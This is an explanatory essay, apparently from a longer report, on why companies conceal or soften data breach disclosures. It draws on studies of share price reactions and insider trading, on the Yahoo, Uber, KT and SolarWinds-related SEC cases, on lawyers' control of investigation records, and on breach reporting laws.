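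A company can also choose not to search for intruders. It then has less to conceal, and the disclosure rule applies only to breaches it knows about. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a company that chooses how much to spend on learning about its own product and may face a fine if it hides what it finds. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the company from looking. Breaches are somewhat different, because an undetected intruder can keep doing damage, which gives the company its own reason to search. An AI developer may have less reason to search when its model has harmed someone else.

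Finally, some companies disclose breaches that, under the rule, they would do better to hide. Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, and that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found more forecasts of bad news than models of voluntary disclosure could explain. These managers may fear lawsuits over late news, or may want a reputation for candour so that investors believe them in future. The calculation can also include customers' trust. If candour were worth $0.5 billion to the company in the example, the net cost of disclosure would fall to $0.5 billion and the break-even chance to 12.5%.

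Managers who disclose on principle don't calculate whether concealment pays, so the rule can't predict what they will do. They also make concealment slightly easier for everyone else, because when more companies always announce their breaches, a silent company is more likely to have had none, and investors will mark it down less.

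## Evidence that companies withhold their worst breaches

If companies are most tempted to hide severe breaches, the breaches they conceal should be worse than those they announce. Amir, Levi and Livne tested this in a 2018 study of US-listed companies. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month after outsiders exposed an attack that the company had withheld, but by only about 0.7% after companies announced attacks themselves. Selective concealment would produce that gap, but other factors could too, and share prices don't show why managers withheld an attack. Official records of individual cases are better evidence of motive. For Yahoo, Uber and the South Korean phone company KT, these records point to fear of regulators or to failures inside the company more than to fear of investors.

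### Announced attacks and exposed attacks

Amir and colleagues combined two databases of cyberattacks and checked the dates against news reports and company filings. This left them with 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015, which they divided into three groups:

| Group | What happened | Attacks | Average abnormal return, first days | Average abnormal return, about a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
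| Announced | The company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld | The company knew for at least two days and said nothing until outsiders found the attack | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | Outsiders found the attack, and the company called it immaterial or didn't respond | 86 | +0.27% | not given |

The shorter period runs from the day before the news to three trading days after it, and the longer one ends 30 trading days after it. The researchers subtracted the market's return from each share's return instead of estimating how closely each share follows the market. Only the falls for withheld attacks were statistically significant.

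The results were similar when the researchers counted an attack as withheld only if the company had known about it for at least 14, 21 or 30 days. These longer periods allow for companies that need more than two days to find out what happened. The researchers also found no withheld case in which an enforcement agency had asked the company to keep quiet.

Two other measures also suggest that withheld attacks are worse, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. On a severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and announced ones 4.32. Companies estimated the damage from withheld attacks at 1.81% of their market value, against 0.62% for announced ones, but only 32 companies across the two groups gave an estimate. The size of the share price fall is also uncertain. Amir and Levi put it at about 2.6% for withheld attacks in an earlier version of the study, *Do Firms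 Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*

### How strongly investors must suspect an attack

The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors must be before a manager speaks up. At the disclosure threshold, where announcing an attack costs a manager as much as staying silent:

loss from announcing = probability that silence hides an attack × average loss from hidden attacks

For the average loss from hidden attacks, Amir and colleagues used the 3.56% fall. To find the threshold, they assumed that the losses from announced attacks are spread evenly between zero and the threshold. The threshold is then twice the average announced loss, or 1.44%. Dividing one by the other gives the probability:

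1.44 / 3.56 = 0.40

On this estimate, managers announce an attack only when investors already believe there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened. The 40% figure is neither the share of attacks that companies hide nor the chance that outsiders will discover a hidden one.

The estimate also varies a lot with the method. It is 45% when calculated from the returns of the first few days, and 69% when calculated from the companies' own damage estimates. Without the assumption that losses are evenly spread, the data support only a minimum of 20%.

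The 1.44% threshold also seems too high. It implies that investors mark down silent companies by 1.44% on suspicion alone, yet Amir and colleagues argue that investors rarely have reason to suspect any particular company. A more likely explanation for the figure is that many companies announced attacks for reasons outside the model, such as state laws that required them to notify customers. Some of those attacks would have been bad enough to hide, so including them raises the average announced loss, and with it the estimate. The 40% is therefore better evidence of what the model implies than of what investors believed.

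### Other explanations for the larger fall

When outsiders expose a breach, investors learn both that it happened and that managers kept quiet about it. Part of the larger fall in share price may therefore be punishment for concealment. Amir and colleagues found some support for this. After they controlled for the severity index and company characteristics, share prices still fell about 1.2 percentage points further for withheld attacks than for announced ones. However, some of that gap may reflect differences in severity that the index missed, and the cruder the index, the larger that share would be.

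The evidence on delay is ambiguous too. Companies that waited at least two weeks before announcing an attack themselves did no worse than those that announced sooner, although only 20 companies waited that long. But when outsiders exposed an attack, the company's shares fell over the following month by an average of 4.83% if it had known for more than two weeks and 1.30% if it had known for less. Investors may punish long concealment more harshly, or companies may hide their worst attacks for longest.

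The researchers used differences between state laws to separate the two explanations. Companies incorporated in states that required them to report certain breaches to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere. A state's reporting law should affect whether a company discloses an attack but not how bad the attack is, so comparing states could isolate the effect of withholding. Withholding appeared to raise share prices by 20 points in the first few days and lower them by 12 points over the longer period, but only the first estimate was statistically significant. Amir and colleagues concluded that withholding does not in itself hurt returns. But companies incorporated in the stricter states withheld only six attacks, and the link between the laws and withholding was weak, so these estimates can't settle the question.

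Which explanation is right matters for the concealment rule. If investors punish concealment, the withheld attacks were less severe than the 3.56% fall suggests. Companies would also lose more from being caught, and so have a stronger reason to announce attacks.

A third possibility is that outsiders find severe breaches more easily. Suppose that companies suffer 100 severe breaches and 100 mild ones, and hide half of each kind. Outsiders then expose 20 of the 50 hidden severe breaches but only five of the 50 hidden mild ones. Four fifths of the exposed breaches are severe, compared with half of the announced ones, even though companies hid both kinds equally often. Amir and colleagues' results held when they corrected for breaches coming to light more often in some industries than in others, but that correction doesn't account for differences in severity within an industry.

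The way the researchers sorted the attacks may also widen the gap. They left an attack out of the withheld group if outsiders found it and the company called it immaterial, which could remove mild attacks from that group, but they kept mild attacks that companies had announced. Together, the withheld and immaterial attacks had an average abnormal return of about −0.34% in the first few days, almost the same as the announced ones. Separating immaterial attacks is reasonable because companies have no duty to tell investors about them and may not have known about some of them before outsiders did. But the main result depends heavily on the companies' own descriptions of which attacks were material.

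Nobody knows how many breaches stay hidden. The researchers compared the publicly known attacks in their data with the totals in Verizon's annual reports, which include anonymous cases from security firms. About 38% of attacks in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average rate, which implies an average of about 5%. That average probably understates how often listed companies' breaches become public, since many of the anonymous victims are likely to be private companies. Even so, a manager who expected a breach to stay secret would probably often have been right.

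### Executives with shares to lose

If managers conceal breaches because they fear investors' reactions, those whose own wealth depends on the share price should conceal the most. Amir and colleagues compared companies whose top five executives held more stock and options than the median with the rest. The high-stock companies withheld 33% of the attacks they suffered, and the others withheld 23%. Only the high-stock companies tended to withhold their more severe attacks.

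This is the most direct statistical support for the investor explanation. Unlike the size of the share price fall, it can't easily be explained as a punishment for concealment. But it is based on only 133 attacks, and companies that pay their executives in shares may differ from others in ways that also affect disclosure.

Companies that withheld attacks also had fewer financial analysts following them than companies that announced attacks (an average of 9.9, compared with 14.1), so they may have expected less scrutiny. They had reported more weaknesses in their internal financial controls too, which could mean that their managers were more willing to hide bad news, or that bad news took longer to reach the people who could announce it.

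The same three researchers then asked whether insiders sold shares before investors knew about a breach, and summarised the results in *Insider Trading and Disclosure* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An executive who expects the company to announce a breach takes a risk by selling first, because the announcement will make the sale look suspicious. If the company plans to say nothing, the sale is less likely to attract attention.

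The study covered 192 attacks on 120 companies. For each attack, the researchers compared insiders' net trading in the weeks before the news with their trading two to four months or more earlier. They found no unusual selling before companies announced attacks themselves. At companies that withheld attacks, insiders sold more as the day of discovery approached. The sellers were top officers, who were most likely to know about the attack and to influence what the company disclosed.

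These sales suggest that the officers expected the share price to fall if the news came out. They don't establish that the officers kept quiet to protect the price, since executives could sell while the company stayed silent for another reason. The withheld group also contained only 33 attacks. Executives sometimes sell even when the company goes on to disclose the breach. Jun Ying, a former Equifax chief information officer, sold nearly $1 million of shares about a week before the company announced its 2017 breach.

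Amir and colleagues found less of this selling in states with stricter reporting requirements. By contrast, *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that insiders' trading profits rose after states began to require disclosure, especially at companies at high risk of a breach. The first result concerns sales around known attacks and the second concerns the laws' effect on companies more generally, so they do not directly contradict each other. But together they leave it unclear whether a duty to disclose reduces insider trading.

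*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the main study's researchers, says that companies most often justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably fear of litigation. The researchers doubt that the share price is the immediate worry. The two fears overlap because shareholders bring some of the lawsuits. Customers bring others, which privately owned companies also have to worry about.

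Security vendors also publish surveys in which staff report that managers told them to keep quiet about a breach, but these are weak evidence of concealment. The vendors benefit from alarming results, nobody can check the anonymous answers, and a manager who asks for silence during an investigation may intend to report the breach later. The surveys also can't establish why the manager wanted silence. Emails, sworn testimony and investigators' findings are much more useful for that.

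### Yahoo's silence about its 2014 breach

Yahoo's security team knew within days of a December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen the usernames, email addresses, encrypted passwords and other details of hundreds of millions of users, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018). Staff called this data the company's "crown jewels". The team informed members of senior management and the legal department, but Yahoo didn't tell investors until almost two years later, in 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon.

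In the meantime, Yahoo filed several quarterly and annual reports that described data breaches as a risk, although the company had already suffered an enormous one. The SEC also found that Yahoo had not told its auditors or outside lawyers, who could have advised it on whether to disclose the breach.

The SEC faulted Yahoo for failing to investigate properly and for lacking procedures to get reports from the security team to the people who decided what to disclose. The official investigations did not establish that anyone had kept quiet to protect the share price or the sale to Verizon. The sale could explain the silence in 2016, since a buyer might pay less for a company that has lost its users' data, but it is a poor explanation for the silence in early 2015.

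A committee of Yahoo's board reached a similar view. It "did not conclude that there was an intentional suppression of relevant information", according to the company's annual report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. It was unclear how well people outside the security team had understood the evidence of theft, but the committee found that the legal team knew enough to justify further inquiry. A board has an interest in finding confusion rather than deceit, especially when shareholders are suing, so its conclusion deserves some caution. The SEC had less reason to be lenient, but its published findings also concern a failure to assess and disclose the breach, not a plan to hide it.

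Yahoo paid a $35 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. It had already agreed to pay $80 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over the non-disclosure, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. The board withheld chief executive Marissa Mayer's 2016 cash bonus, and the company's top lawyer resigned, as Fox Business reported in *Yahoo Finds Failures By Senior Executives in Data-Breach Response*. These penalties give managers a reason to disclose a breach only if they recognise that there is something to disclose, and some of Yahoo's senior executives did not, if the board committee was right.

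### Uber's payment to its hackers

The record at Uber is much clearer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating the ride-hailing company over a 2014 breach and had asked about any other unauthorised access to users' personal information. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

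Sullivan's staff quickly confirmed the theft. The hackers had 600,000 driver's licence numbers and records on about 57 million users. They had got in much as the 2014 intruder had, by finding login keys in Uber's code. Some of the data was unencrypted, although Uber had told the FTC otherwise.

Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and that anyone outside the security group was to be told the investigation did not exist. Uber then paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement but did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the company's data was encrypted.

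Sullivan's team knew that the breach would "play very badly" because of what Uber had already told the FTC about encryption, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). Fear of investors' reaction is a less likely motive. Uber had no publicly traded shares in 2016, so it had no share price that could immediately fall, although its private investors could still have valued it less. Prosecutors also accused Sullivan of putting his own reputation and Uber's ahead of users. All of these fears may have played a part, but only fear of the FTC is supported by both the timing and the documents.

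In terms of the concealment rule, Uber paid $100,000 to lower the chance of discovery, and it kept the breach secret for about a year. In 2017, Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan misled him about the breach, but Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. A new chief executive had less to lose from admitting a predecessor's cover-up than from joining it. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and drew up a stricter one.

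Uber's year of silence also harmed others. Its agreement with the hackers kept the breach secret but left them free to attack other companies. After Uber paid them, they broke into Lynda.com, an online learning company, and tried to ransom its data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). In upholding the conviction, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Uber could not make the hack lawful afterwards by signing an agreement with the hackers. Sullivan asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the case, and the court listed his petition for its conference of 25 June (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026).

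### KT's infected servers

In a more recent case, South Korea's privacy regulator fined KT 53.9 billion won ($37.4 million) in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *KT fined $37.4 mil. over data leak via illegal base stations* (2026). The fine was for poor security that let hackers connect to KT's network through illegal mobile base stations and take the data of 16,647 people. KT noticed the intrusion only after customers complained about unauthorised payments, so it was not withholding the breach before then.

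While investigating KT, the regulator found an older breach that the company had known about. Malware had infected 38 of KT's servers in March 2024, and KT had not reported this to the government, as 안 (2026) describes in *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억…"불법 펨토셀로 1만6647명 정보 유출*. KT deleted logs from some of those servers during a security check in 2025. It then told the regulator that it had kept no relevant data, but handed some over after a forensic examination found signs of the deletion. The regulator referred KT to the police for obstructing the investigation.

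In December, police referred former managers from KT's information security office to prosecutors on suspicion of deliberately scrapping servers after a hack, according to *'서버 폐기' KT 前 직원 송치에···은폐 의혹 LGU+ '초긴장'* (김, 2026). Police believe the managers did so to hide the breach, but no court had ruled on the allegation when the report appeared.

If the allegation is true, people at KT wanted to conceal the breach, but it is not clear whom they feared. The reported conduct fits fear of the authorities better than worry about KT's share price, because deleting logs and scrapping servers mainly keeps evidence from investigators. A company that only wanted to avoid alarming investors could have stayed silent without destroying anything. Staff may also have wanted to hide their own mistakes from their superiors.

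### Late reports from an agency without shareholders

Services Australia, the government agency that runs Australia's Medicare and welfare payments, has no investors, so its record is one way to test the investor explanation. The agency holds data on about 27 million people. It reported 165 serious data breaches to the privacy regulator between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the agency reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

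Australian law gives an organisation 30 days to assess whether a suspected breach is serious enough to report. If it is, the organisation must notify the regulator and those affected as soon as practicable. Much of the delay occurred during the assessment. The agency took longer than 30 days to assess 123 of the 170 confirmed breaches in a slightly different count.

Services Australia staff identified 20,648 potential privacy incidents in three years, of which 144, or about one in 143, turned out to be serious breaches. In internal briefings, the agency blamed the growing number of reports for slower processing. It also told auditors that notifying people was complicated because staff had to find the right addresses and check whether anyone was vulnerable. These explanations are plausible but incomplete, since the agency's own internal audit in 2023 examined delays in notifying affected people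 and found "no clear or apparent reason" for them.

The agency aimed to tell the regulator about each breach within three business days of an assessment. It missed that target for 42 of 49 breaches in 2024–25, but for only four of 13 in the first quarter of the next financial year. Such a quick improvement suggests that a backlog was more likely than secrecy to have caused the delays, although the agency was also under audit at the time, which may have encouraged it to report sooner.

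The audit is good evidence that long delays can happen without any fear of a falling share price. A listed company that reports a breach after 50 days may just have been slow, so the delay alone is little reason to think it was protecting its shareholders. But an agency without shareholders can still fear ministers, newspapers and the privacy regulator, so the audit doesn't rule out embarrassment as a cause. It also doesn't show that investors have no effect on companies, which would require comparing agencies with similar organisations that have shareholders.

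The breaches were also smaller than those at Yahoo or Uber. About a third affected between 11 and 100 people, and none affected a million or more. A closer test of the theory would be to check whether public agencies also take longest to report their worst breaches. If they do, share prices can't be the only reason companies hide theirs.

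## Softening the news by timing and wording

A company that announces a breach can make the news seem smaller by choosing the day and the wording. US companies have tended to disclose breaches on days with plenty of other business news, and their share prices fell less on those days. Some companies have told investors that a breach could happen when one already had. Lawyers also limit what investigators write down, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Some of this caution is reasonable, since early information about a breach is often wrong.

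### Announcing a breach on a busy day

Investors and journalists can only follow so much news at once, so a breach disclosed on a busy news day may attract less attention. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) tested whether companies take advantage of this. They studied more than 8,000 US breach disclosures from 2008 to 2018, recorded by the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center. They used the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the business news was each day, which they called news pressure.

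Simply comparing busy days with quiet ones could mislead. A big breach is itself news, so it might make a day busy even if the company had picked the day at random. Foerderer and Schuetz dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is an outside factor that changes the supposed cause but has no other link to the outcome. Theirs was the calendar of companies' quarterly results, according to TUM's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022), the Technical University of Munich's account of the study. Many companies report their results on the same days, and everyone knows the dates in advance. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

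1. Use the results calendar to predict how busy the news will be each day.
2. Check whether companies disclose more breaches on the days with high predictions.

One company's breach can't change a calendar that other companies set weeks earlier, so the breach doesn't distort the prediction. The prediction also leaves out surprises such as earthquakes, which no company could have planned around.

Companies disclosed 4.44% more breaches on days when predicted news pressure was one standard deviation higher. The sample averages about three disclosures per working day, so this small shift amounts to roughly one extra disclosure for every eight such days. Most breaches disclosed on busy news days would probably have come out then anyway. But the method would miss other tactics, such as publishing late on a Friday, so it may understate how often companies time disclosures to avoid attention.

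The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, for breaches with internal causes, and for leaks of health data or login details. A company that leaked data through its own mistake can't blame a hacker, so it may have more reason to avoid attention. It may also have more control over when the news comes out, because no hacker could reveal the breach first.

### Whether companies chose the day on purpose

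Foerderer and Schuetz interpret the pattern as deliberate, but their evidence is statistical, and it has other possible explanations.

The biggest weakness is that the results calendar might affect breach disclosures in some way other than by making the news busier. When a company prepares its quarterly results, its executives, lawyers and auditors review what they need to tell investors. That review could prompt them to disclose a breach they had been investigating, perhaps alongside the results. Breaches would then cluster on busy days even if no company was trying to avoid attention. Severe breaches would cluster most, because they matter most to the accounts. This explanation would look much less likely if the pattern remained after excluding every breach disclosed near the company's own results.

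Companies were more likely to disclose internal mistakes on busy days. Embarrassment explains this better than an accounting routine does, because an employee's mistake shouldn't matter more to the accounts than a hack of the same size.

A misleading pattern could also arise because companies publish both financial results and breach notices mainly on working days. A fair test therefore has to compare similar days of the week and times of year. If the recorded date is the day a state authority posted a company's notice, the company may not have chosen it.

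Companies had some choice over when to disclose a breach. State deadlines ranged from 30 to 90 days, according to TUM. Companies report results every three months, so one with 90 days could nearly always wait for a busy news period, while the people whose data leaked went unwarned. In *Firms Time Announcements of Data Breaches to Bury the Bad News* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Foerderer recommended cutting the deadline to three days. The data end before the SEC introduced its four-day filing rule for material breaches, so listed companies may now have less freedom to choose the date.

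### How much a busy day saves

In a separate event study, Foerderer and Schuetz estimated that a breach disclosed on a day of average news pressure reduced a company's market value by a median of $347 million, compared with $85 million on a day when news pressure was one standard deviation higher. INFORMS presented this $262 million difference as the effect of strategic timing. But the estimate compares two levels of news pressure, and a company that disclosed on a busy day by luck would benefit as much as one that had planned it. The difference is therefore better evidence of how much companies could save by timing their disclosures than of how much they have saved by doing so.

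The true benefit could be larger if companies choose to announce their worst breaches on busy days, because those breaches would probably cause bigger losses and hide some of the advantage. It could also be smaller if investors catch up later, because the busy day would then have only delayed part of the loss.

Foerderer and Schuetz suggest that timing might explain why earlier studies of share prices reached different results. It probably explains only part of the difference. If companies shift the dates of just a few disclosures in every hundred, the average reaction can't change much unless those few are among the worst.

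Being able to announce a breach on a busy news day may also make companies less tempted to conceal it. In the earlier example, where announcing a breach cost $1 billion, concealing it was cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below 25%. If announcing on a busy day cut that cost by about three quarters, to $250 million, the threshold would fall to about 6%. A rule that stops companies from choosing the day could therefore lead some to conceal breaches instead, unless concealment also becomes riskier.

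A company can also distract investors with good news. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2014, reports that share prices fell by an average of 0.27% after a disclosure, and that companies released more positive news than usual on the same day. Each extra positive report could raise the return by 0.47%, more than enough to cancel the average fall. Real good news would presumably have raised the price whenever it was released, so the company may gain little in the long run. But the price would barely move on the day of the disclosure, so an event study would understate the breach's cost.

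### Describing a breach as a risk

Companies can also soften a breach through the wording of their reports to investors. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, over how they had described intrusions linked to the same attack. Russian hackers had inserted malware into a version of Orion, a network monitoring program from the software company SolarWinds, according to The Record's *Four cyber companies fined for SolarWinds disclosure failures*. The SEC alleged that all four companies learned in December 2020 that the attack had affected them, according to a law firm's client memo, *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Mukhi, Odell and colleagues, 2024).

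The table gives the SEC's version of events, which the companies neither admitted nor denied.

| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Hackers had breached its systems twice and stolen gigabytes of data | Attacks "could" lead to the loss of information | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had reached 145 files as well as emails, and it could examine only 44 of the files | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
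| Check Point | Hackers had spent months in its network, installing and removing software | It encountered intrusions "from time to time", none with a material effect | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Hackers had accessed encrypted login details for about 31,000 customers and taken more than half the source code of the affected projects | Hackers had targeted a few customers and downloaded some "incomplete" code | $990,000 |

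Unisys and Check Point made their statements in the risk factors section of their annual reports, which lists what could go wrong for the business. Both left the wording almost unchanged after the breach. Nearly any company could truthfully write that hackers might steal its data, so the sentence doesn't help investors tell a breached company from an unbreached one. In the disclosure model, it is equivalent to silence. It may even be worse, because a reader could reasonably assume that a breach described as a possibility hasn't happened yet.

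The SEC had already brought similar charges against Yahoo and Blackbaud, a software company whose customers include charities. According to The Record, Jorge Tenreiro, the acting head of the SEC's cyber unit, said that the ban on half-truths also applied to risk factors.

These statements don't prove that executives meant to deceive anyone. The SEC accused the companies of negligence, which doesn't require intent. At Unisys, news of the intrusions took months to reach senior management because the company had no procedure for passing it on, so some of the people responsible for the filing may not have known its wording was out of date. Reusing last year's risk factors also takes less effort than rewriting them. Outdated wording can mislead investors whether it results from negligence or concealment.

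Avaya and Mimecast disclosed their breaches, but the SEC objected to what they left out. Mimecast told investors about a stolen security certificate, the link to SolarWinds and the downloaded code. It gave far more detail than Check Point, yet its penalty was only $5,000 smaller. A company that compared the two cases might conclude that disclosing more does little to reduce a penalty unless the disclosure is complete. Mukhi and colleagues warned their clients that the SEC would look closely at companies that gave some figures while omitting others.

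The companies have good arguments on their side. Check Point said its investigation found no evidence that hackers accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information. If so, investors missed much less than they did at Unisys. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements and accused their colleagues of judging with hindsight. They argued that investors need to know how a breach will affect the business, and that details such as the percentage of code stolen wouldn't matter to a reasonable investor.

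Three months earlier, in July 2024, a federal judge had taken a similar view, dismissing most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself and ruling that the company had adequately conveyed how serious its breach was. The four settlements never went before a judge in that way, so they are better evidence of what the SEC considered misleading than of what the law forbids.

The penalties were also small, at about $7 million in total. They don't measure how much the companies gained from their wording, if anything. But if vague wording can save a company even a tenth of the $262 million that Foerderer and Schuetz associate with a busier day, a $1 million fine won't deter it.

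### How lawyers shape the record

A company's disclosures to investors depend partly on what its investigators write down, and lawyers often control that. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the security firm CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). An important reason is legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain material from the people suing it. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the investigators, both protections may extend to the investigators' work.

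A company can't use privilege to keep the breach itself secret, and it must still notify customers where the law requires it. But state notification laws require only limited information. A company that provides this information and uses privilege to protect everything else can often avoid explaining how the intruder got in or why nobody stopped the intrusion.

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

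Many lawyers said they had become more cautious after court rulings, including one in 2020 involving the bank Capital One, made them doubt that privilege would protect these reports. One lawyer obtained written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and went without them at least 75% of the time afterwards. By giving plaintiffs better access to reports, the rulings may therefore have reduced the number written.

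Lawyers also edit the reports that do get written. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, and less willing when it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. The written record therefore makes breached companies look more careful than they were.

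The findings also reach fewer people. Lawyers often restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company's staff, and limit which employees can see the conclusions. They routinely refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police, for fear that sharing it would end the privilege. Some summarize the findings themselves, which investigators compared to a game of "telephone" because the lawyers often introduced mistakes.

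These habits could make disclosures vaguer, because executives who hear only a brief oral summary may know little more than they tell investors. The habits could also make it harder for outsiders to establish later who knew what. Emails and other internal records were central to the cases against Yahoo and Uber, and a company that puts less in writing leaves less of that evidence.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They chose people known for handling breaches, and they took notes instead of recording because recording made participants uncomfortable. They sent their findings back to the participants, who mostly agreed with them. The same researchers and a fourth author also held a workshop to check their conclusions for *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). That paper also draws on 69 interviews, apparently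 the same ones, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Lawyers defend privilege by arguing that it encourages frankness. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's guide, maintains that "the goal is not to hide adverse facts" but to let companies analyse a breach candidly without opponents taking their words out of context. The worry is reasonable, because investigators may recommend nine improvements, some of them standard advice meant to sell further services. If the company adopts three and is breached again, the other six become evidence against it.

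But privilege can't encourage frank reports if lawyers don't trust it enough to allow written ones. A lawyer who did favour written recommendations told Schwarcz and colleagues that leaving them out would look like a "transparent effort to hide information from plaintiffs". The researchers propose protecting a company's response to a breach whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence. This would let investigators write freely while giving outsiders the main facts.

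### The case for saying little at first

The best defence of vague wording is that early statements are often wrong, as Coupang's first count of affected accounts was. A company may be accused of misleading investors if its figure is too low, or may needlessly alarm customers and lower its share price if it is too high. A phrase such as "a limited number" is harder to disprove than a specific figure.

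Avaya's case shows the limits of this defence. Two months after learning of the breach, Avaya could examine only 44 of the 145 files the hackers had reached, so it couldn't know whether the other 101 contained anything sensitive. It could have told investors exactly that, and the statement would have remained accurate whatever the files turned out to contain.

The defence also weakens with time. In 2022, more than a year after it learned of the intrusion, Check Point used nearly the same general wording as it had before the attack. By then it had investigated and could have reported its findings, including that it had no evidence that hackers had taken anything sensitive.

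Saying little may not even protect a company from lawsuits. IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) describes research on companies that expected to miss analysts' earnings forecasts. Those that waited until the last few weeks of the quarter to admit it were 45 times more likely to face shareholder lawsuits than those that did so in the first few weeks. The researchers couldn't observe when each company learned the bad news, and the late group may have had worse news to report. After a breach, customers can sue as well as shareholders, and an early announcement may do less to prevent customers' claims because they are suing over the loss of their data.

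## What breach disclosure laws changed

Laws now require companies to tell customers, regulators or investors about breaches, within time limits that range from 24 hours to about 90 days. These laws seem to have reduced identity theft a little, but there is much less evidence that they stopped companies from concealing breaches. The main US rule on telling investors lets each company decide when its time limit begins. Economic theory also suggests that a duty to report changes little unless someone checks whether companies obey it.

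### Triggers, clocks and recipients

A reporting rule has a trigger (the kind of event that creates the duty to report), a reporting clock (the time allowed and when it starts) and a recipient. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers important sectors such as energy, banking and health care. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 for similar sectors. Listed companies in the US must also follow Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC introduced in 2023, and all 50 states have breach notification laws.

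| Rule | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws | An outsider obtains certain personal data; some states also require a likelihood of harm | Varies: some states set limits, mostly of 30 to 90 days, and others only forbid unreasonable delay | The people whose data it is, and in many states a regulator |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | The data protection regulator, and the people themselves if the risk to them is high |
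| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | A warning within 24 hours of awareness, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report a month later | The national cybersecurity authority or response team |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonably believing that the incident happened; 24 hours from the payment | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA |
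| Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days from the company's finding that it is material | Investors, through a public filing |

One breach can trigger several of these deadlines. Many state laws can apply to the same breach, because they depend on where the customers live. For example, an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify them under California law (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*).

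The penalties also vary widely. In 2009, the maximum civil penalty for breaking the notification law was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida, although many states set no maximum. A $10,000 fine would hardly have deterred a company that expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by announcing a breach. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to report a breach.

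Some of these rules are still changing. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many missed that deadline. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

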